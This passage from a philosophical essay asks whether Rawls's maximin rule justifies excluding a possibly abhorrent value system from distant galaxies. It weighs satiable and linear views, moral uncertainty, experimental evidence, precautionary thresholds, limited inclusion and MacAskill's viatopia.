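The formulas also apply only if people use their resources as well as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than almost all others. They cite Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years of life for the moments of bliss he felt during his epilepsy, though they doubt he would have made the trade. Waste matters much more on the linear view than on the satiable one. If a group uses a 10 per cent share only a tenth as well as it could, it gets 1 per cent of the possible value on the linear view but still gets 99.995 per cent on the satiable one.

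### When both sides can have nearly everything

The example of V borrows its division of space from Forethought, and the division works because the two groups want different amounts of space. Most people in that scenario have common-sense values and turn the Milky Way into a utopia. A smaller group of total utilitarians takes the other reachable galaxies. The one galaxy they give up is only a twenty-billionth of what they could have had.

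For the majority to be nearly satisfied, their view has to level off very early. The satiable view in the table levels off too late, at around 1 per cent of the universe, or 200 million galaxies. With only the Milky Way, it would achieve about five millionths of 1 per cent of its possible value. To get 99 per cent from one galaxy, the 1,000 in its formula would have to be about 92 billion. People who describe their values as satiable therefore also have to say how much would satisfy them.

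The timing of a bargain also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if people bargained now, many of them might get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of. Once they were very rich, their only remaining wants would be ones that keep growing with resources, which would be much harder to satisfy.

Suppose 99 per cent of what someone values is a good life near home, and the remaining 1 per cent is owning as many galaxies as possible. Once she has the good life, she will compete for every galaxy, because she has nothing else to want. She would look insatiable, even though she almost completely meets Rawls's condition of caring little about gains above the minimum. How hard people compete for distant galaxies is therefore poor evidence of how much they would miss them.

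Two linear views can't both do well by dividing the galaxies, because an equal split gives each only half its possible value, and any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Both can do better only if the same resources serve both views. Forethought calls such a use of resources a hybrid good and gives the example of a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which might suit people who value only bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. If a hybrid galaxy is 80 per cent as good by each side's standards as one devoted to its own aims, making every galaxy a hybrid raises both sides from 50 to 80 per cent of their possible value. If it is only 40 per cent as good, both do better by dividing the galaxies.

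A group that starts with few galaxies gains little even from a good hybrid. If V begins with 1 per cent of the galaxies and the holders have the rest, trading in hybrids that are 80 per cent as good could raise V to the equivalent of 4 per cent at most, and only if V kept all the benefit of the trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that linear views will usually find hybrids this good, since each view's most efficient use of resources is probably very specific.

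People with similar values may have less to trade than people with different ones. In one example, Annie and Bob both value worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods in the same act, so Annie and Bob probably each have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with each other.

### Counting goods and bads separately

A satiable view also needs a rule for combining goods and bads. It can subtract the bads from the goods and apply the levelling-off curve to the difference, or apply a curve to each separately and then subtract. Suppose the curve is 100 × (1 − exp(−x)) for x units of either, so that its upper limit is 100. This curve gives the following values for two futures that Moorhouse and MacAskill compare.

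| Future | Counted together | Counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 99.99 | 37 |
| 5 units of good, none of bad | 99.3 | 99.3 |

For a linear view the method makes no difference, since the totals are 9 and 5 either way.

How the holders count goods and bads can determine whether V's contribution matters. Suppose their future contains two units of good and two of bad, and V would add five units of good elsewhere. V raises the future's value from 0 to 99.3 if the holders count goods and bads together, but only from 0 to 13 if they count them separately. The second gain is smaller because the value of the goods was already close to its limit and V does nothing about the bads.

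Separate counting therefore helps the holders meet the condition on gains in Rawls's original wording, since V's good galaxies would add little to a civilisation that already had plenty of good. But it makes the restated condition much harder to meet. The reachable universe has about 10^22 stars. Suppose a utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the limit on goods, and bads count symmetrically. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that a civilisation around every star would then lose more than half its possible value if it devoted one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad things. The holders would have to eliminate nearly all suffering at home for their minimum to be satisfactory.

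Counting goods and bads together is more forgiving, but it has a strange consequence. Enough galaxies of happiness could exactly offset a million galaxies of suffering, leaving a total of zero. Adding one small utopia around a single star would then turn a future no better than extinction into one that achieved most of the possible value. For this reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to count goods and bads separately.

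### A very large universe

A view can be satiable in principle and still be nearly linear for every choice people actually face. Suppose there is a limit on how good the whole universe can be, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humans could then change the universe's total value only slightly, and any smooth value curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. Twice as many good galaxies would therefore add about twice as much value.

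In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove a related result about views on which the value of a world is not simply a sum over its inhabitants. One such view is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. This view looks satiable. Suppose ten billion people now have a wellbeing of 1, and settling all of space would add 10^17 people with a wellbeing of 2. Settling just 1 per cent of it would add 10^15 people and bring the average very close to 2.

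But an average over everyone also includes a "background population" that the choice doesn't affect, such as animals that died long ago and any distant aliens. As this population grows, average utilitarianism comes to rank options the same way as a critical-level view, which adds up how far each new life is above or below a fixed level of wellbeing. Here, that level is the background average. The next table applies the 1 per cent share to population sizes that Tarsney and Thomas use, with a background wellbeing of 0.

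| Background population | Part of the possible gain that a 1% share achieves |
|---|---|
| None | 99.999% |
| 10^13 | 99% |
| 10^20 | 1% |

The middle figure is a very cautious estimate of the number of past mammals, scaled down for their short lives and small brains. The last is based on the assumption that there are a thousand other civilisations, each as populous as ours might become. Average utilitarianism behaves like a linear view only when the background population is much larger than the population the holders or V could create. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates have lived on Earth, which would be enough in this example. That would be far too few if space could support anything like the number of lives Bostrom estimated, and the result would then depend on whether there are large alien civilisations.

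The background can also determine whether extra people count as a gain. If the universe is full of aliens with an average wellbeing of 3, V's happy settlers would lower the average, and an average utilitarian would prefer their galaxies to stay empty.

People with these views could avoid these results by considering only the part of the universe they can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. The restriction can also lead two people with identical values to work against each other because they live at different times and so count different populations. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a similar objection to views that limit the value of the difference humanity makes. Someone with such a view could prefer one gamble even if another offered at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value and a better chance of reaching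 some.

These problems are serious, but some people's values could still be satiable. A parent who wants her children to flourish doesn't want this any more or less because of what may be happening beyond the observable universe. But the problems do make it harder to defend a satiable view as an impartial account of what is good for everyone.

### Whose concern counts

Rawls's condition refers to the chooser's own conception of the good. If the holders want a good life in the Milky Way and nothing else, by their own standards they care very little about the other galaxies. But they are considering V because they suspect those standards may be wrong. If V has a linear view and is right, nearly everything of value is in the galaxies the holders care little about.

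Rawls's parties don't know their conceptions of the good either, but he could say that a minimum of primary goods would serve almost any conception. There is no similar guarantee that a comfortable home galaxy would serve the holders of almost any value system.

The holders could require that the minimum be acceptable on every credible view, but then the condition would almost never hold, since any reasonably broad list of credible views includes a linear one. Or they could average over the views they take seriously. Moorhouse and MacAskill try this with three utilitarian views, giving each a probability of one third. A common-sense utopia confined to the solar system is worth 0.8 of the best feasible future on two of these views and 0.0001 on the third, which is linear. The average is about 0.53, so the holders would still have a lot to gain.

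The average depends on treating the best future as equally valuable on every view, but the holders could compare the views differently. Suppose they are 99 per cent confident in a view on which the utopia is worth 0.8, and 1 per cent confident in the linear view. If the best future counts as 1 on both views, the utopia averages 0.79, leaving 0.21 to gain, so the 1 per cent doubt barely affects the condition. If the utopia counts as 1 on both views instead, the best future is worth 1.25 on the satiable view and 10,000 on the linear one. The average gain above the utopia is then about 100 times the value of the utopia, and the condition fails completely.

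Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first scale. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe people could affect was more than a billion times larger than previously thought. Someone using that scale would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices about a fixed number of lives, which seems absurd. They prefer methods that give linear views more influence over how to weigh possible gains, but these methods could again let a very unlikely view dominate the decision.

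In their comparison of two options, the result depends heavily on the method. The cautious option has a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. The first scale strongly favours the cautious option. A second method, which adjusts each view so that outcomes vary equally in value, slightly favours the cautious option. A third, based on values that pairs of views seem to share, strongly favours the ambitious one.

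The holders can't settle this by examining their own feelings, because they doubt whether those feelings are a good guide. They would need to defend a method for comparing moral views, and whether they judge the condition to be met could depend on the method they chose.

### What people say they care about

Experiments can at least show whether people lose interest in gains once they have a decent minimum. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) reports on 98 experiments with groups of five university students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic design, the students studied four principles for distributing income and passed a test on them. They made practice choices for small amounts of real money, drawing their income class from a bag. Then they discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one, without knowing what income each would receive.

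In one practice problem, the distribution with the highest minimum gave the poorest class $15,000 a year and the richest $21,000. Another gave them $12,000 and $32,000. People who met Rawls's condition would have had no reason to accept a lower minimum for a chance at the higher income.

Of the 81 groups that agreed on a principle, only one chose to maximise the lowest income, and ten chose to maximise the average income. About 78 per cent chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a specified minimum. Groups in North America set this minimum at a little over 10,000 dollars on average, roughly the poverty line in the experiment, while Polish groups set it at nearly 20,000.

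The students wanted both protection from poverty and gains above it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who made much the same criticism of Rawls. People insure their houses because losing one without being able to replace it would be a calamity. That doesn't commit them to improving the worst outcome, whatever they must give up, once that outcome is tolerable. Later experiments had similar results. Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, found that people chose more equal distributions when they did not know their own position, but only a minority followed maximin. *Decisions behind the veil* reports wide support for utilitarianism.

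These results count against assuming that people stop caring about gains once they are sure of a minimum. They are weaker evidence about how people would value larger shares of space, because the students were playing for a few dollars, and almost anyone can use a higher income, while another galaxy is useful only to someone with plans for it.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied attitudes to a vast future more directly. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who gave the expected ranking then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Someone who cares mainly about the immediate deaths should choose the first two, while someone who cares mainly about losing humanity's future should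 choose the last two.

| What participants read | British participants who chose the second difference | American participants who chose the second difference |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A description of a very long, very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Most people evidently care about a long and wonderful future once someone describes it to them, but the alternative in this study was extinction. Participants weren't asked whether a utopia across billions of galaxies would be much better than one near home, so a person with a satiable view could choose the second difference every time without contradiction. Another part of the research is more relevant. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was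 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint, which suggests that many of them don't hold a linear view about numbers of lives.

People's answers also don't translate easily into priorities. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. But another sample, asked to rank eight issues, put it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

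In an experiment by Coleman and colleagues with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people, to make the greater scale of extinction more vivid. This lowered the median probability at which they thought preventing extinction should come first, from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But when they divided limited resources between extinction and other problems, they gave extinction no significantly higher priority than the control group did. If the researchers had asked only the first question, they might have concluded that priorities had changed. A survey about distant galaxies that asked only one such question could easily mislead in the same way.

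Even reliable answers would establish only what people care about. If Rawls's condition concerns the holders' actual values, a survey could help show whether they meet it, but not whether V is right that the distant galaxies matter. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, which surveyed the public about rationing care for newborn babies, says that moral conclusions can't be deduced from such findings. The findings can still contribute to what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* similarly suggests that philosophers may need to re-examine their reasoning when they reach a conclusion far from the public's intuitions. A strong public preference for gains above the minimum would give the holders a reason to check the argument for forgoing those gains.

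Frohlich and Oppenheimer also think a principle has some ethical standing if impartial people from different backgrounds agree on it, and they found that the students' backgrounds did not predict what their groups chose. This makes it less likely that the result reflects a local prejudice. But it doesn't rule out a mistake that all the students shared, and failing to see why distant galaxies matter could be such a mistake.

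## Whether the worst outcomes are unacceptable on both sides

Rawls's condition on losses requires that the options maximin rejects have outcomes one can hardly accept. Including V seems to meet this condition, since an abhorrent V could fill distant galaxies with suffering. But excluding V could also end badly, by wasting nearly everything worth having or by leaving victims whom only V's followers would have helped. The condition does not cover these outcomes, because it applies only to the rejected options.

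### When every option could end badly

Suppose a patient has to choose between an operation that could leave her blind and one that could leave her paralysed, and she finds both prospects unacceptable. If she thinks paralysis is worse, maximin selects the operation that might blind her. But neither operation is safe, and she would surely ask how often each one goes wrong before acting on that ranking.

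Rawls thought it unwise for his parties to gamble because they had a "ready alternative" that secured a satisfactory minimum. The patient has no such alternative. The option she rejects could lead to an intolerable outcome, as the condition on losses requires, but so could the option she chooses. She can still use maximin to decide, but Rawls's reason for following it no longer applies.

She might prefer the operation that is less likely to go wrong at all. This is close to maxipok, Bostrom's advice to maximise the chance of an OK outcome, and it can conflict with maximin. Suppose the holders find both a future worth 1 and one worth −200 unacceptable, and V has a 20 per cent chance of being right and a 10 per cent chance of being abhorrent. Exclusion then has a 20 per cent chance of ending unacceptably and inclusion only 10 per cent, so on this approach they should include V. But this treats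 the two bad outcomes as equally bad. When the difference between them is counted, exclusion has the higher expected value, by about 12 points.

### Unacceptable or only disappointing

Some people would deny that the holders are in the patient's position. They would say that a future without great evils is at worst disappointing, even if it lacks most of the value it could have had. Rawls's examples of intolerable outcomes are slavery and the loss of religious freedom, which somebody has to live through, whereas nobody has to live through the absence of a flourishing galaxy.

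This view also keeps the word "unacceptable" useful. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) writes that if humanity survives, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. If every such future were unacceptable, the word would apply to most of the likely outcomes and be little help in choosing between them.

The opposing view starts from extinction. Most people would call it unacceptable for everyone to die tonight, even painlessly and in their sleep, and part of the reason might be the loss of everything that could have come afterwards. On the example's scale, an empty future is 100 points worse than the best attainable one, and a future worth 1 is 99 points worse. Anyone who objects to extinction mainly because of the lost future can hardly call a future worth 1 merely disappointing. People who object mainly to the deaths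 could still call it that, and most participants in Schubert and colleagues' study seemed to object mainly to the deaths until they read about a long and very good future.

The lack of complaints settles nothing either. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, observe that people who don't exist can't complain about their nonexistence.

The first view fits Rawls's condition better, because what people can accept depends on what they would have to live with. But it gives the holders only limited help, because Rawls required the guaranteed minimum to be satisfactory, and a tolerable future may not be. The view also applies only if the holders' own civilisation has no hidden victims.

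In the milder version of the example, the worst V could do is leave the universe empty. Rawls's conditions then don't support maximin, whether or not the holders can accept losing nearly all possible value. If they find that loss only disappointing, they have little reason to call an empty future intolerable, at least when nobody dies to bring it about, so the condition on losses fails. If they find it unacceptable, the minimum that exclusion guarantees is unacceptable too.

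### Outcomes that nobody can compare

The scores of 1 and −200 also assume that the holders can compare a barren future, in which nothing terrible and almost nothing good happens, with a cruel one, in which trillions of minds suffer. Clarke's examples of disasters that people may be unable to rank, extreme global warming and extreme famine, at least harm people in similar ways.

The two futures might not be equally bad even if neither is worse than the other. If they were equal, a slight improvement to one would make it the better of the two. Suppose one future contained a billion cruel galaxies and the holders could rescue one galaxy. That would improve the future, but someone who couldn't compare the two futures before probably still couldn't. Maximin could not then rank exclusion and inclusion.

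The difficulty matters less if there is a third option. Suppose a compromise would at worst waste many galaxies, but would create no suffering and still achieve much more good than the barren future. Its worst outcome would be better than those of the other two options, so the holders could rank it first without deciding which of the other two was worse.

### Which worst cases are credible

Gardiner's realism requirement limits the comparison to credible outcomes. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021) combines this requirement with a rule of "inverse linkage", under which worse possible catastrophes require less evidence to justify precautions. The rule applies only to threats that meet a minimum standard of plausibility. Limited evidence might therefore be enough to halt a scheme for dimming sunlight to cool the planet, if there are good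 grounds for taking the danger seriously. But fears about the 5G phone network would not justify precautions, however terrible the imagined harm, because they have no credible scientific basis.

Inverse linkage doesn't favour either side in the case of V, because both worst outcomes are astronomical. If the holders lowered the standard of evidence for V's cruelty, they would have to lower it just as far for the possibility that V was right.

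They would also have to decide whose view of the harm counts. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, mention a $15 million highway project in Texas that stopped for several weeks in 2012 because a cave spider believed extinct was found there. Environmentalists and construction workers disagreed profoundly about how much its extinction would matter. If a harm counts as severe whenever anyone thinks it is, almost every harm will qualify. If everyone's assessments are averaged, entrenched interests on each side could keep the average about the same regardless of the real harm. V's followers would consider their exclusion a catastrophe, while the holders might consider it a minor loss, so the two groups could demand different standards of evidence for the same outcome.

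The choice of standard can determine the conclusion. Suppose the holders distinguish four possibilities and have a rough idea of how credible each is. The percentages here are invented, and only their order matters.

| Possibility | Credibility | Exclude V | Include V |
|---|---|---|---|
| V is mistaken but harmless | 86.5% | 90 | 88 |
| V is right, and the holders have no hidden victims | 10% | 1 | 95 |
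| V is abhorrent | 3% | 90 | −200 |
| V is right, and only its followers would notice the holders' victims | 0.5% | −300 | 95 |

Raising the threshold removes the less credible possibilities from the bottom of the table.

| Lowest credibility that counts | Worst outcome of exclusion | Worst outcome of inclusion | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −300 | −200 | Inclusion |
| 1% | 1 | −200 | Exclusion |
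| 5% | 1 | 88 | Inclusion |
| 20% | 90 | 88 | Exclusion |

The recommendation reverses each time, although V and the evidence stay the same. If the holders trusted the percentages enough to calculate expected values, inclusion would be ahead by only about one point.

Hopster rejects the charge that precaution is too sensitive to where the threshold lies, because there are clear cases on either side of it even though its location may be vague and contested. This is a good answer to the fears about 5G. It is less helpful for V, because the worst cases in the table are all less fanciful than those fears and less well supported than the melting of an ice sheet.

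The holders could ask for a specific explanation of how each disaster might happen. V's doctrine of eternal punishment might provide one for the −200, and a serious argument from V's followers that the holders' digital workers suffer might provide one for the −300. Both disasters have partial precedents, since people have built institutions to torment enemies and have dismissed minorities who were right about slavery. Neither has a precedent on the scale of galaxies, so a standard strict enough to rule out one would probably rule out the other.

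### When the estimate itself is doubtful

The holders might be unsure how much to trust their own judgement of what is credible. Carter and Peterson distinguish the probability of harm from the probability that someone has estimated it correctly. Suppose the holders put the chance that V is abhorrent at 0.1 per cent, but are only 10 per cent confident in that estimate. If they multiply the two, they get 0.01 per cent, so knowing less about V makes it look safer. Carter and Peterson think this conclusion is clearly wrong.

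The alternative is to set a separate threshold for each figure, but then tiny differences can have large effects. A risk could count as negligible while a much smaller one does not, because the estimate of the smaller risk is slightly less reliable and falls below the threshold.

Hopster defends multiplication as long as the chooser keeps the outcome fixed at the worst one that is realistic. Weaker evidence for that outcome then makes it less credible, and the feeling that uncertainty calls for more caution comes from imagining that something even worse could happen. This is reasonable if the second figure measures how much the evidence supports the outcome at all. But the holders' doubt is about whether their 0.1 per cent is too low. Multiplying by their confidence treats the chance of harm as zero in every case where the estimate is wrong. If the chance would average 5 per cent in those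 cases, the overall chance is

0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.51%,

about 45 times the original estimate. The calculation is simple, but the 5 per cent is a guess about how wrong their guess might be.

### Adding limited inclusion

The holders could also choose limited inclusion. Suppose its rules would hamper V a little if V were right. If V were abhorrent, the rules would prevent mass suffering, but the holders would lose a lot to waste and policing.

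| | V is right | V is mistaken but harmless | V is abhorrent | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude V | 1 | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| Include V without conditions | 95 | 88 | −200 | −200 |
| Limited inclusion | 80 | 88 | 40 | 40 |

Maximin now selects limited inclusion, and the guaranteed minimum rises from 1 to 40. The original choice seemed to be between caution and ambition partly because the cautious option was so poor.

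Rawls's conditions come closer to holding, but still don't fully hold. The holders could gain up to 55 points above the minimum of 40, and they might not find that minimum satisfactory. The condition on losses is also in doubt, because exclusion is now one of the rejected options and its worst outcome is 1. That condition holds only for people who think such a future is unacceptable, not just disappointing.

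The holders may not need maximin here, because limited inclusion has the highest expected value across a wide range of estimates. If r is the chance that V is right and a is the chance that it is abhorrent, limited inclusion is better than exclusion when 81r is more than 2 + 48a, and better than unconditional inclusion when a is more than a sixteenth of r.

| Chance that V is right | Limited inclusion has the highest expected value if the chance that V is abhorrent is between |
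|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% and 4.3% |
| 10% | 0.6% and 13% |
| 20% | 1.3% and 30% |
| 30% | 1.9% and 46% |

Holders who give V a 20 per cent chance of being right cannot decide between only two options if the chance that V is abhorrent could be anywhere from 3 to 9 per cent. When limited inclusion is also available, the answer is the same throughout that range.

All this depends on enforcement. If an abhorrent V could credibly break the rules, −200 is again a possible outcome and maximin again favours exclusion, however unlikely the failure is. But if V has a 20 per cent chance of being right and a 10 per cent chance of being abhorrent, limited inclusion still has a higher expected value than exclusion unless an abhorrent V would break the rules more than about 39 per cent of the time.

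The realism requirement makes this difference worse. Engineers might reduce the chance of failure from one in ten to one in a thousand without changing maximin's recommendation. If one further improvement made failure too unlikely to count as a realistic possibility, the recommendation would switch to limited inclusion. Maximin would therefore give the holders no reason to pay for improvements that fell short of that point.

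But exclusion needs enforcement too. V's followers might escape in a small spacecraft and then have their galaxies without any guards. If this is credible, exclusion could also end at −200. All three options would then have the same worst outcome, and maximin could not choose between them. Holders make an unfair comparison if they count every possible failure of the guards under limited inclusion but assume that a total ban on settlement would work perfectly.

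### Tolerating the intolerant

Rawls considered a similar problem on a smaller scale when he asked whether a tolerant society may suppress a sect that would suppress others if it had the power. He argued that the sect has no right to complain, because someone who complains in good faith appeals to a principle that both sides accept, and the sect rejects equal liberty. But this doesn't entitle anyone to suppress it. Citizens have a duty to uphold a just constitution, and they may restrict the sect's freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security or the institutions of liberty are in danger. They may still force its members to respect other people's rights.

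On this model, the holders could not exclude V merely because V would have excluded them. The holders could restrict what V's followers do without restricting what they believe. V's followers could not build a hell, but they could still believe that sinners deserve eternal torment and teach this to their children, as long as the children were free to leave.

Rawls also cared about the grounds for a restriction. Thomas Aquinas defended the death penalty for heretics by arguing that corrupting the faith is worse than counterfeiting money, which was a capital crime. His argument depends on religious premises that others need not accept. John Locke would have denied toleration to Catholics and atheists because he thought they could not be trusted to keep the bonds of civil society. Rawls thought Locke was mistaken, but noted that experience could correct such a mistake. If the holders permanently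 excluded V because they predicted it would be cruel, no experience of V could show that they were wrong.

A tolerant society has another protection. Rawls expected people who benefit from their liberties to become loyal to the institutions that provide them, so an intolerant sect would tend to become tolerant. He made an exception for a sect that started too strong or grew too fast to be changed this way, and admitted that philosophy alone could not resolve that case. A value system with its own fortified galaxies would probably be such an exception, because its followers would not need their neighbours for trade or protection and might never meet them. Holders who want V to become more tolerant therefore have reason to let its followers settle nearby first, among people they depend on.

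### Small shares

Another way to limit the danger is to give V only a small share, as Forethought recommends for easily satisfied views. Suppose that V receives 1 per cent of what it would get under unconditional inclusion, and that any harm it does is proportional to its share.

| Kind of view V holds | V is right | V is mistaken but harmless | V is abhorrent | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
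| Satiable, nearly satisfied by the small share | 95 | 90 | 87 | 87 |
| Linear | 2 | 90 | 87 | 2 |

If V's view is satiable, this is better than limited inclusion in every column, and the holders could gain at most 8 points above the minimum. If the view is linear, a small share is barely better than exclusion.

The holders would therefore have to find out which kind of view V is, and V's followers might have reason to mislead them. If linear views received larger shares, a group that could be content with one galaxy would gain by claiming to want a billion. The followers also might not know which kind of view V is.

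The harm may not be proportional to the share either. A group might need only a single star system to punish one particular set of enemies, and it could use the same few resources to threaten its neighbours. If 1 per cent of the galaxies were enough for an abhorrent V to do nearly all the harm it wanted, the worst outcome would still be close to −200. A small share limits waste much more reliably than it limits cruelty, so the holders would probably need to enforce the ban anyway.

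### Putting off the decision

The holders could also leave the distant galaxies empty until they know more. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) makes the most developed case for aiming at an intermediate stage of this kind. A viatopia is a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares this to lost adventurers, who may not know where to go but can still climb to higher ground and look around.

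MacAskill extends Rawls's idea of primary goods to whole societies, which need some things whatever their aims. These include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. A viatopia might also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win out over time.

Postponing the choice would be much better than making it now if the holders learned the truth in the meantime. Suppose V has a 20 per cent chance of being right and a 10 per cent chance of being abhorrent. Excluding V now has an expected value of about 72, and limited inclusion about 82. Waiting for a perfect study of which kind of value system V is, and then acting on the result, would have an expected value of 91, before subtracting the losses from the delay.

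Under maximin, the holders should not wait for a study, even a good one, if it could credibly mistake an abhorrent V for a right one. The worst outcome of trusting it would be −200, so the rule would favour permanent exclusion. People who want to postpone the decision because they expect to learn something are therefore not reasoning by maximin, even though postponement sounds cautious.

MacAskill's own definition of a viatopia does not depend on worst cases either. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), a version of the essay with notes, he counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 50% chance of that outcome and a 50% chance of painless extinction would qualify. For moral views on which value has no numerical scale, he suggests a different definition in the notes,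 which requires a very low probability of an astronomically bad outcome. Holders worried about the −200 would want that protection whichever view they took.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because V's followers would be excluded until the decision, and those who died before then would never use their galaxies. MacAskill thinks superintelligent AI could keep the delay short, but reflection might not settle the question. Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's essay, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most people seem poorly equipped to reflect on their values. Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why anyone should be better at describing a viatopia than a utopia.

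Mathers also noticed that the essay did not mention concentrated power. Somebody has to keep the galaxies empty during the wait, and any group able to stop all the others from settling them may also be able to take them. MacAskill wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, but the same stability could protect a caretaker who refused to give up control. Shared control would make a takeover harder, but it would also let more groups block a decision after the wait.
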